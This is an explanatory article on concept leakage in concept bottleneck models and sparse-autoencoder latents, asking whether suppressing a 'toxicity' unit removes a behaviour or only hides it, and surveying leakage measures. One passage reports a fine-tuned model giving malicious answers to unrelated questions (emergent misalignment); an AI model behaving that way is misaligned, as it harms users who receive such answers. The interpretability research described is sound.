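# Concept leakage and whether suppressing a labeled latent removes a behaviour

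## Concept units, labeled latents and what it means to remove a behaviour

Concept leakage occurs when a human-labeled unit inside a neural network holds information that its label does not mention and that later parts of the network can use. Researchers first described the problem in concept bottleneck models, mostly image classifiers that predict named properties ("black wings", "bone spur") before they predict an answer. It also matters for language models, because developers now look for internal units that match labels such as "toxic" and suppress them to try to stop a behaviour. Whether this removes the behaviour or only hides it depends on what information the unit and the rest of the network hold.

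### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary classifier maps an input x to an answer y with no labeled stage in between. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits this path in two. A concept predictor g turns the input into a list of numbers, one per concept, and a label predictor f turns those numbers into the answer, so the model computes f(g(x)). One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identifies 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. People have to label the training examples with concepts as well as answers, but new inputs need no labels.

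The same design would suit a website that filters comments. The input is a comment, the concept units are labeled "toxicity", "insult" and "threat", and the output is whether to hide the comment. All the information the label predictor gets about the comment has to pass through those three units, but the design doesn't restrict what information they carry.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model:

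- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor learns to match the human labels, and the label predictor learns the answer from the human labels themselves.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, in the same way, and then fits the label predictor on its predictions.
- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

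As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that independent training keeps the units closest to their human meanings. However, its label predictor trains on true concepts and then works with predicted ones, which may be noisy. Only joint training lets errors on the answer adjust the concept units, and this is the important difference for leakage. If the toxicity unit could improve the final decision by carrying a little information beyond toxicity, joint training pushes it to do so.

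The format of the concept values also affects how much information they can carry. The label predictor receives a hard concept as 0 or 1, which can carry at most one bit. It receives a soft concept as a probability such as 0.83, or as a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. These continuous values can carry far more. Papers define the two terms differently. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses "hard" and "soft" for the format of the values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hard" for models with binary concepts and independent training, and "soft" for models with probabilities and joint training, so results under the same name may come from different set-ups.

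Much of the design's appeal is that people can correct its concept units. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that unit's value, and the label predictor recomputes the grade. A moderator could do the same when a harmless quotation scores 0.9 on toxicity. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. If the unit holds a probability, the new value is simply 1 for present or 0 for absent. Choosing a value is harder for logits, because no particular logit means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training values for a concept that is present and the 5th for one that is absent. Language models raise the same difficulty, since someone has to decide what value counts as "off".

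### Activations, sparse autoencoders and where labels come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the token's activation. Ordinary training doesn't label these numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the hypotheses that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that models use more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. If both are true, each number helps represent many concepts, so an observer can learn little from any one number.

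A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller tool that tries to pull the directions apart. Researchers train it on recorded activations while the language model itself stays fixed. It works in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each of its latents,

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions d_i in proportion to their strengths:

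x = b + f_1(x)d_1 + f_2(x)d_2 + … + e.

Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and high total activation, so that only a few latents are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models such as Pythia-70M. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on each token.

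The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% outside every latent. If some information about toxicity is in this error, turning down a latent will not remove it.

A latent can be labeled before or after training. In a concept bottleneck model the label comes first, and training makes the unit match it. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot this way with four labeled neurons: one for harmless user messages, one for harmful ones, one that makes the reply benign and one that makes it toxic.

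An SAE learns its latents first, and a person or another model names them after inspecting them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a toxicity latent this way in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared the activity of 2.1 million latents before and after that training, picked the 1,000 with notable increases, and tested which of these could bring out or reduce the malicious answers. Ten stood out, and they described each one by looking at the texts on which it was most active. For latent number 10, these were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent.

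A name given to a latent after inspection summarises its strongest examples and may fit the weaker ones less well. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent of Templeton and colleagues, for example, also responds faintly to other landmarks. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, warns that such names give a false sense of security. To measure leakage in such a latent, somebody must first produce true values to compare it against, which a unit trained on labels already has.

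### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. The weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. Wang and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation of every token. A positive multiple pushes the model toward whatever the latent stands for, and a negative one pushes it away.

Clamping holds a latent at a chosen value whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents to several times their usual maximum, and sometimes to negative values, which a latent never takes on its own. Clamping to zero is ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, distinguish this zero-ablation from mean-ablation, which replaces the latent's value with a reference average. Adding a fixed multiple of the latent's direction changes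 every activation by the same amount, whereas zero-ablation changes an activation only where the latent was active. In Guo and colleagues' set-up, neither operation changes the reconstruction error.

Suppression is steering or clamping intended to stop a behaviour. The moderator who overwrites the toxicity unit with 0 does the same thing as a researcher who ablates a toxicity latent, and Park describes intervention as clamping values in the label predictor's input. But the comment filter has just two other units, while the language model has millions of other latents, a remainder that the latents don't explain, and many more layers.

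### An overfull unit, and a concept outside its unit

The word "leakage" can refer to two separate failures. In the first, a unit carries information beyond its labeled concept. For example, the toxicity unit's value may also pass later layers information about whether the comment is about politics, so setting it to zero removes that information too. In the second, information about toxicity also reaches the output by a path outside the toxicity unit, so some of it remains when the unit is set to zero.

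Parisini and colleagues define overfull units using mutual information, which measures how many bits of information one quantity gives about another. In their definitions, concepts-task leakage occurs when a learned concept contains more information about the final answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage occurs when a learned concept contains more information about another concept than the true concepts contain about each other. They need the true concepts as a baseline because some overlap is legitimate. For example, insults tend to be toxic, so even a perfect insult unit contains some information about toxicity.

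An invented example connects the two failures. Suppose that half of all comments are toxic, half of the toxic ones are insults, and no harmless comment is an insult. The insult unit outputs 0.95 for insults, 0.20 for other toxic comments, and 0.05 for harmless comments. Rounded to 0 or 1, these outputs always match the human label, so an accuracy check finds no errors. Whether a comment is toxic is one bit of information. The true insult label provides about 0.31 bits of it, while the unit's unrounded output provides the whole bit, because every toxic comment scores above 0.1 and every harmless one scores below. The interconcept leakage is the difference, about 0.69 bits.

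If the toxicity unit is set to zero, the label predictor can still separate toxic from harmless comments without error by using the insult unit, which carries information about toxicity as well as its own concept. Rounding the insult unit's value before passing it on would reduce the information about toxicity but still leave 0.31 bits.

A concept can also influence the answer without going through its unit, even when every labeled unit is clean. Some designs add a side channel, a path from the input to the answer that bypasses the concept units. Koh and colleagues point out that this prevents clean interventions on a single concept, because the side channel may carry that concept too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage and treats the side channel as one more representation that all the concepts share.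 That classification is reasonable, but leakage through a side channel needs a different remedy from leakage within a unit, because cleaning up the toxicity unit does not affect a path that bypasses it.

In an SAE, the other path may be a neighbouring latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that was active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", because a latent for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Similarly, a toxicity latent could be inactive on one slur because a latent for that slur carries the toxicity information. Ablating the toxicity latent would then have no effect on that slur, since the toxicity latent was already zero there.

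### Four senses of "removed"

A claim that someone has removed toxicity from a model can mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Sense | Test | What a pass means with the toxicity unit at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Collect replies to a fixed set of prompts | None of the replies is toxic |
| Unusable | Vary whatever toxicity information is left and watch the output | The later layers cannot turn it into a different output |
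| Unreadable | Train a probe of a stated kind on the activations | The probe does no better than chance at detecting toxicity |
| Durable | Train the model further, within a stated modest budget, and test again | Toxic replies do not come back |

A test can show that a behaviour is absent only on the prompts it uses. A different language or an odd phrasing may bring the toxic replies back, which would mean that the capability remained and the behaviour had stopped only on the test set. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Removing all three is not always desirable. A chatbot that could not recognise an insult would be a poor moderator, and the chatbot of Sun and colleagues has separate neurons for detecting harmful messages and for writing toxic replies.

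A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information can be decoded, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this is not evidence that the model uses it. A probe may therefore detect toxicity in activations even if the model makes no use of that information. A model may also use information that a probe misses, so the order in the table is a rough ranking, and each sense does not necessarily imply the ones above it. A linear probe, for example, can only take a weighted sum, so it may miss information that a more flexible classifier would find. Sun and colleagues trained one layer of their model until a linear classifier could no longer predict the concepts from it, and they took this to mean that the layer held no information about them. A linear probe suits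 their model because the next layer is also linear. Most layers of a language model are not linear, so a failed linear probe there would leave open whether later layers can still use the information.

Researchers often describe these operations in terms that overstate their effect. Sun and colleagues use "concept unlearning" for switching off a concept neuron or deleting its weights in the final layer, and they describe this as making the model forget the concept. Either step stops that neuron from influencing the output, but it doesn't change the earlier part of the network that computes the neuron's value, or any other neurons that carry the same information.

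A claim that suppression is durable must state how much extra training it covers, because any capable model can learn toxicity from scratch given enough toxic text. A useful test measures whether the suppressed model becomes toxic sooner than a model that never had the behaviour. The test must also specify whether the clamp stays on during the extra training. If the clamp is removed, ablation alone provides no durability, because the weights never changed and the toxic replies can return before training begins.

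## How a concept unit comes to carry more than its label

A soft concept unit leaks because its value depends on more than whether the concept is present. The unit computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, then squashes it into a number between 0 and 1. Training moves inputs with the concept to one side of a boundary and inputs without it to the other. But the unit's value also reflects how far each input lies from the boundary, so it might be 0.90 for one toxic comment and 0.99 for another. If the difference between those comments matters for the final answer, a later layer can learn to treat the two values differently.

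Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built an artificial dataset that isolates this effect. Its points form four clusters at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above zero", and the correct answers for the four clusters, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Both answers occur on each side of zero, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the answer. A soft unit that applies a sigmoid to the height outputs a different value for each cluster, about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. A label predictor that used these soft values got 85.6% of the answers right. When Lockhart and colleagues rounded the values to 0 or 1, its accuracy fell to 49.5%, about chance.

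### Why joint training rewards leakage

Suppose the comment filter should hide toxic comments unless they quote abuse to report it. Half of the toxic comments are such quotations, and the filter has no "quotation" unit. If the label predictor receives only the information that a comment is toxic, its best option is to give each label a probability of 0.5. Its standard loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) is then 0.69. Now suppose the toxicity unit outputs 0.90 for quotations and 0.99 for other toxic comments. The label predictor can use this difference to reduce its loss almost to zero. The concept loss rises by only about 0.05 on average, because both values are still close to 1.

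In this example, joint training favours the leak unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 14. Raising λ further is not a reliable fix, because a gap between 0.98 and 0.99 would carry the same information and add only about a tenth as much to the concept loss. The label predictor would, however, need larger weights to use it.

The idea of concept leakage comes from two 2021 papers, which Park and Espinosa Zarlenga still cite when they define it. In the first, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether joint training has this effect on the knee X-ray task. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. A single concept gives little information about the arthritis grade, so a model that passes on only that concept should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they also predicted the grade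 from the radiologists' true value for the same concept. Errors are measured in grades.

| What the label predictor reads | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Predicted values, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predicted values, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted values, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

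The jointly trained models did far better than the true concepts allow. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the jointly trained unit, almost as low as for the same model with all ten units. That one unit must have carried most of the information the full model uses to grade a knee, because the label predictor had no other source.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences a unit. On the bird task, the "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird, and the "leg color" unit did not focus on the leg. These maps are weaker evidence of leakage because every image of a species in their bird data has the same concept labels, so a model can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the leg colour from that. The independently trained model had the same diffuse maps, although its training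 did not reward the concept predictor for carrying extra information about the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that existing saliency methods may not suit this purpose.

The design of the label predictor, the final part of the model, also affects how much the concept units leak. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that if this predictor is too simple for the task, training compensates by putting extra information into the concept values. The paper shows this for a unit labeled "athletic performance", whose values already differed according to the model's predicted class early in training, when the unit was still poor at detecting its concept.

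### Leakage when the concepts come first

In the X-ray experiment, sequential training gave errors close to those from the true concepts. This suggested that training the concept predictor before it has any contact with the final task could prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can still occur with this approach.

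Their main experiment asks whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts: "is a 4" and "is a 5". If all ten digits are equally common, the true concept labels settle the answer for two of them. The other eight are half odd and half even, so the label predictor has to guess. The best possible accuracy is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

Mahinpei and colleagues used a more extreme version. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor given only those values could reach just 50% accuracy. They trained the concept predictor, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its probabilities. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

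Lockhart and colleagues ran both versions. They describe the concepts as 3 and 4, which are also one odd and one even digit, so the same calculation applies.

| Digits in the data | Limit with true labels | Rounded concept values | Soft concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| The two concept digits removed | 50% | 50.5% | 67.3% |

The version with all ten digits is a fairer test of a trained concept. Without any 4s in the training data, the "is a 4" unit is only trained to output "no", so it never learns to detect a 4. Its high score mainly shows how much information an arbitrary function of an image can carry. With all ten digits, the gain from soft values is less than five percentage points, but it still comes from information that the labels don't contain.

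Mahinpei and colleagues traced the leak to the way the images vary. They found that the first principal component, the direction along which the images differ most, predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy on its own. The two concept values followed this direction closely, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67, although nobody had trained the units to do this. Each unit's score measures position along some direction in the data, and these directions happened to overlap with one that separates odd from even digits.

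In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They took images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values, and labeled each image by the side it fell on. With one such concept, the true labels predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy, and the soft values with 59%. With 100 concepts, the accuracies were 78% and 92%, compared with 99% for a network that read the pixels directly. A label predictor's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task, because the units may simply preserve much of the input between them.

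Park ran a similar check on newer models by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so the labels no longer matched the images. On a task with 100 classes, where chance is 1%, the accuracy of a model with hard concepts fell to 1%. A model with continuous concept values still reached 65.3%, almost its normal accuracy. This model normally takes its concept scores from a system that matches images with text, and it filters out concepts that it learns badly. The result shows how much information the continuous values can carry, but Park had to turn off the filter to get it, because the filter would have discarded every shuffled concept.

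The amount of leakage also depends on details that seem unrelated to the concepts. In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues described each example with two numbers and assigned it one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The raw concept scores reached 95.9%, because the concept predictor had barely changed the layout of the data. Squashing the same kind of scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%.

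Sequential training leaks only because the label predictor is trained on the predicted values and can learn to use the extra information in them. Independent training prevents this, but it produces the same concept predictor, so the extra information is still in the unit. Another network trained on the unit's values could use it.

### Spare units and decorrelated units

A natural response is to give the model another place to encode the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. A model given only the first two concepts can determine the answer when they agree but can do no better than chance when they differ, which limits its accuracy to 75%. A jointly trained model with only those two units reached more than 90%, so the units must also have carried information about the third concept.

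Mahinpei and colleagues measured the leaked information with the AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The two labeled units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, which fell to about 0.69 when the researchers added a third unit with no label. In a model with all three concepts labeled, the first two units still predicted the third with an AUC of about 0.65. The unlabeled unit therefore removed more than half of the additional leakage caused by the missing label, but not the leakage that occurs even when all three concepts are labeled.

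Mahinpei and colleagues report that the spare unit did not reliably represent the missing concept, since its AUC was 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 across runs. That figure probably understates what the unit learned. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the label predictor can reverse the sign, and a spread this wide means some runs were far from 0.5. In practice, nobody can know in advance what an unlabeled unit will hold, and in some runs the spare unit also carried information about the two labeled concepts.

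Another response is to make the units statistically unrelated. Concept whitening is a training method that removes correlations between a layer's dimensions and aligns some of them with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the task of deciding whether a digit is below 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but gave "is a 3" no dimension of its own. They then trained a separate network to identify the concepts from a single dimension. It could identify any of the three from any dimension with over 95% accuracy.

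This happens for two reasons. First, zero correlation rules out only straight-line relationships. A number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 has no correlation with its square, yet it determines the square completely. Second, each "dimension" in this model is a small grid of values covering the image. The standard checks reduce the grid to one number, which can look pure, while the next layer may use patterns across the whole grid. The final weights were also misleading, because the 1s and 2s matter equally for the answer but their dimensions received weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Mahinpei and colleagues took these results from one training run that passed the usual checks, so the results show that a model can pass and still leak, but not how often this happens.

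### Where joint training puts the extra information

If joint training hides information in concept values, it might use an arbitrary code that differs between models. Cunningham had proposed combining several trained models to get more interpretable representations. Follow-up experiments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, tested whether such a combination could filter out the hidden information. The hope was that a label predictor trained on several models with different codes would have to rely on the concepts they shared.

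The experiments used the bird images with their original labels, which vary from photo to photo. Most research replaces those labels with the majority label for each species, which makes the task much easier. Jointly trained models identified about 70% of the species, and sequentially trained ones about 40%. Replacing every concept value with the human label cut accuracy to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the sequential ones. Noisy labels probably explain part of both drops, but the joint models' much larger drop indicates that they depended on values the labels don't reproduce.

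The joint models apparently expressed the hidden information through the ordinary meaning of the concepts, for example by slightly raising "striped wing" for species that the label predictor already associated with stripes. Two joint models that started from the same pretrained network could exchange concept values with almost no loss of accuracy. A label predictor from sequential training even did better with a joint model's concept values than with its own, although it had never trained on them. Freezing the label predictor would therefore not prevent this kind of leakage.

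The largest changes tended to occur in concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. The units for these concepts normally carry little information, so they have room for more. The similarity between models depended on their shared pretraining, since models trained from scratch did not encode the information in the same way. Those models were much less accurate, which makes the comparison uncertain. Mixing the models did not filter out the leak. A small classifier could identify, with 82% to 98% accuracy, which of two models had produced a set of concept values, so a label predictor could learn to decode each model's values separately.

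### A minimum without a maximum

All of these results are consistent with a general argument by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that training a unit to predict a concept ensures that the unit contains information about that concept, but not that it contains nothing else.

Information theory makes this precise. Let X be the input, C the true concept and Z the unit's value. If the unit computes its value from the input alone, then

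I(Z; X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C).

The left side is all the information the unit carries about the input. The first term on the right is the information it carries about its concept, which concept training increases. The last term is the information the unit still carries about the input once the concept is known. Almudévar and colleagues require this last term to be zero for every unit. The unit's value can then depend on the input only through the concept, so all toxic comments must produce the same value, or the same distribution of values.

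The insult unit in the earlier example fails this condition because its value separates toxic from harmless comments that share the label "not an insult". Here, the extra information equals the interconcept leakage. In general, the condition is stricter than Parisini and colleagues' definitions. A unit that meets it has neither concepts-task leakage nor interconcept leakage, but a unit whose value changed with a photo's brightness would fail it even if brightness were unrelated to the answer and the other concepts.

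To limit the information a unit carries beyond its concept, Almudévar and colleagues propose minimal concept bottleneck models. These add a second small predictor, the representation head, which predicts the unit's value from the true concept. The unit's value includes random noise, so each input produces a distribution of values. Training penalizes the difference between that distribution and the one the representation head predicts, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over the data, this penalty is never smaller than the extra information, I(Z; X | C), so reducing the penalty to zero removes that information.

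The noise is essential because without it, a label predictor could in principle use any difference between two values, however small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the unit's average value differs by 0.1 between two equally common groups of toxic comments, the value carries at most about 0.002 bits about which group a comment belongs to. The representation head also makes interventions less arbitrary, because it supplies a typical value for "present" and one for "absent". However, a model with strict maximums cannot use anything its concept labels leave out, even if the answer depends on it.

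### Does the argument apply to any supervised latent?

The equation holds for any latent that a network computes from its input, whether or not the input is an image or the network has a bottleneck. This includes a language-model neuron that developers have trained to detect toxicity. If the training rewards only correct detection, high accuracy doesn't show what else the neuron carries.

If a unit trained to detect toxicity scored every toxic comment exactly 1 and every harmless one exactly 0, its value would carry no information beyond the label. The usual loss pushes values toward these targets, but more weakly as they get closer. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 on a toxic comment reduces the loss by only 0.009, but the logits behind those two probabilities are 4.6 and 6.9, which a later layer can easily tell apart. Values also vary because some comments are ambiguous. If 60% of people would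 call a comment toxic, the best possible output is 0.6, which gives more information about the comment than one person's yes or no.

The argument shows only that a unit can carry extra information. How much it carries, and whether later layers use it, depends on the training. In the digit experiment with all ten digits, soft values added less than five points, while joint training on X-rays put most of the task into one unit. A language model is closer to joint training, since its layers normally learn together to reduce one error. Leakage into a supervised neuron is therefore plausible, but it has to be measured in each model.

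SAE latents are trained without labels and aren't guaranteed to carry a minimum amount of information about a concept, so a "toxicity" latent may miss some toxic text as well as respond to other things. The sparsity penalty limits the latents' total activity but doesn't tie any of them to a human concept. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that researchers who study the internals of language models tend to accept leakage as unavoidable and try to confine each concept to a known component. For suppression, confining the concept is a separate requirement from setting a maximum on what the unit carries. In a concept bottleneck model without a side channel, maximums on all the units would also stop toxicity from reaching the answer through the insult unit, except where the true concepts overlap. In a language model, a maximum on a single toxicity neuron would not limit what the other neurons carry.

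## Measuring leakage when the true concept labels are known

Measuring leakage means comparing the information in a learned concept with that in the true one. This requires examples with both true concept labels and correct answers. Researchers have proposed several measures for concept bottleneck models, which can give different results for the same model because they count different parts of the extra information.

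Most of them rely on mutual information. The entropy H(y) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the answer y before seeing anything else. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer if both outcomes are equally likely, and less if one is more common. The conditional entropy H(y | c) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning c. Mutual information is the difference between them:

I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c).

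It is zero only if c and y are unrelated.

### Subtracting the true concept's information

Parisini and colleagues' score for concepts-task leakage applies this directly. For concept i, with true label c_i and learned value ĉ_i, it is

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y)).

Dividing by H(y) puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative difference means the unit has learned its concept poorly, so it counts as zero. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

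Suppose the comment filter should hide half of all comments, so H(y) is 1 bit. The true toxicity label agrees with the right decision 80% of the time, both for comments the filter should hide and for those it should keep. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the label is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits,

so the label carries 0.28 bits about the decision. Now suppose that the learned toxicity value allows a predictor to make the right decision 95% of the time. The same formula with 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.29 bits. This is the most uncertainty that can remain at that accuracy, a result known as Fano's inequality. The learned value therefore carries at least 0.71 bits, and the excess is at least 0.43 bits. The normalised score is also at least 0.43, because H(y) is 1.

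The score for interconcept leakage compares pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

The insult unit from the first section carried 0.69 bits more about toxicity than the true insult label did. If the toxicity unit outputs only two values, which always match its label, the normalised score for this pair is 0.82 − 0.35 = 0.47. The normalisation is less reliable for continuous values, because their entropy depends on the units and can be negative. Only discrete values guarantee a score between 0 and 1.

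Counting how often each value occurs also doesn't work for continuous values, so Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which works from the distances between examples. It finds the distance from each example to its nearest neighbours on both quantities together, then counts how many examples are within that distance on each quantity alone. Lower counts indicate a stronger relationship. Since the two leakage scores can move in opposite directions, Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if at least one score is clearly higher and the other isn't clearly lower.

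Both scores cover only one or two concepts at a time, so they can miss information spread over several units. Suppose two units each carry a bit that looks random on its own, and the filter should hide a comment exactly when the bits differ. The two units together determine the decision, but both scores are zero because neither unit alone has any information about the decision and the two are unrelated to each other. An older measure, the Niche Impurity Score, was meant to cover such groups of units, but Parisini and colleagues found that it was very high even for models that cannot leak.

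Subtraction can also hide a leak. If the toxicity unit misses some toxic comments, it might lose 0.2 bits of the true label's information about the decision. If it also gains 0.2 bits about the decision from other features of the comment, the loss and the gain cancel and the score is zero.

### Information beyond the true concepts

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this cancellation. They define leakage as the information that the learned values give about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts:

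I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

c and ĉ are the full lists of true and learned concepts. This quantity is never smaller than the simple difference I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c), because ĉ and c together give at least as much information about the answer as ĉ alone. In the example where the toxicity unit loses 0.2 bits and gains 0.2 bits, this quantity would include the gain.

However, the conditional measure doesn't count information about other labeled concepts. If the filter should hide exactly the toxic comments, the true toxicity label determines every decision. The conditional measure is then zero even though the insult unit also encodes toxicity, whereas the concepts-task score for that unit would be 0.69. A developer who plans to switch off the toxicity unit needs to know about this leak, so the conditional measure alone is not enough.

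Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate leakage separately for different groups of examples. They first train a decision tree on the true concepts to sort the examples into groups. They then test whether a second tree can split any of these groups further using the learned values of the concepts that defined that group. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so a new split cannot come from allowing smaller groups. The reduction in entropy from the split is the estimated leakage.

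In the earlier example where the filter should keep quotations of abuse, the first tree puts all toxic comments in one group. Half of them are quotations, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The learned values are 0.90 for quotations and 0.99 for other toxic comments, so a split at 0.95 separates them perfectly. The leakage is therefore 1 bit in this group, and it is zero among harmless comments. Measuring leakage by group shows a developer where it occurs, but a tree that splits on one value at a time can miss information that depends on a combination of values.

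Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same quantity for a whole model by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other also receives the learned values. Each classifier's average loss on new examples estimates one of the two entropies, and the difference between the losses estimates the leakage. The probabilities must be well calibrated, so Makonnen and colleagues first adjust each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right.

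They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. Some of these determined the true concepts, while the others affected only the learned values and the answer. Assigning more features to the true concepts leaves fewer to leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 such divisions, varying the amount of data, the amount of noise and the number of concepts.

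The estimate fell as expected in nearly all set-ups, but its stability varied:

- XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable of the three classifiers they tried. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise.
- Larger datasets and lower noise made the estimates more stable, and the trend was clearer with 2,500 features than with 500.
- With 50 concepts, the estimates were generally higher than with 200.
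- A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. This happens when the classifier with more inputs predicts worse on new examples than the one with fewer.

Makonnen and colleagues checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction, not whether they matched the true number of bits. An imperfect classifier tends to overestimate the remaining uncertainty, and the difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low. Their results therefore support using the method to compare similar models, but are weak evidence that any particular estimate is accurate. The learned values were also constructed for the test, except in a preliminary check on jointly trained models. In that check, the estimate behaved as expected when the weight on the concept loss changed.

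### Measures based on accuracy

A simpler approach is to check whether a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0),

where ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the worked example above, this is 95% − 80%, or 15 percentage points. The handwritten-digit experiment in the previous section relied on the same comparison.

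When there are only a few yes-or-no concepts, the best predictor gives the most common answer for each combination of concepts. With 112 bird attributes, most combinations never occur, so researchers have to train a classifier instead, and a poor classifier makes the leakage look larger than it is. Kalampalikis and colleagues also make an exception for models with a side channel, which can exceed the limit without any leakage in their concept units.

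This measure can be zero even when the units leak heavily. For example, with all ten concepts, the jointly trained X-ray model described earlier still graded knees less accurately than a predictor that used the true concept values, because errors in predicting the concepts lowered its accuracy more than the leaked information raised it.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by adding concepts gradually. They sort the true concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. They then train two linear classifiers, one on the true labels and one on the learned values, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. The first few true concepts should predict the answer badly, so if the learned values do much better, they must carry information from elsewhere.

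At each step, Debole and colleagues subtract one classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, from the other's. They count negative gaps as zero and average over all k steps:

LEAK = (1/(kZ)) × Σ max(F1_learned − F1_true, 0),

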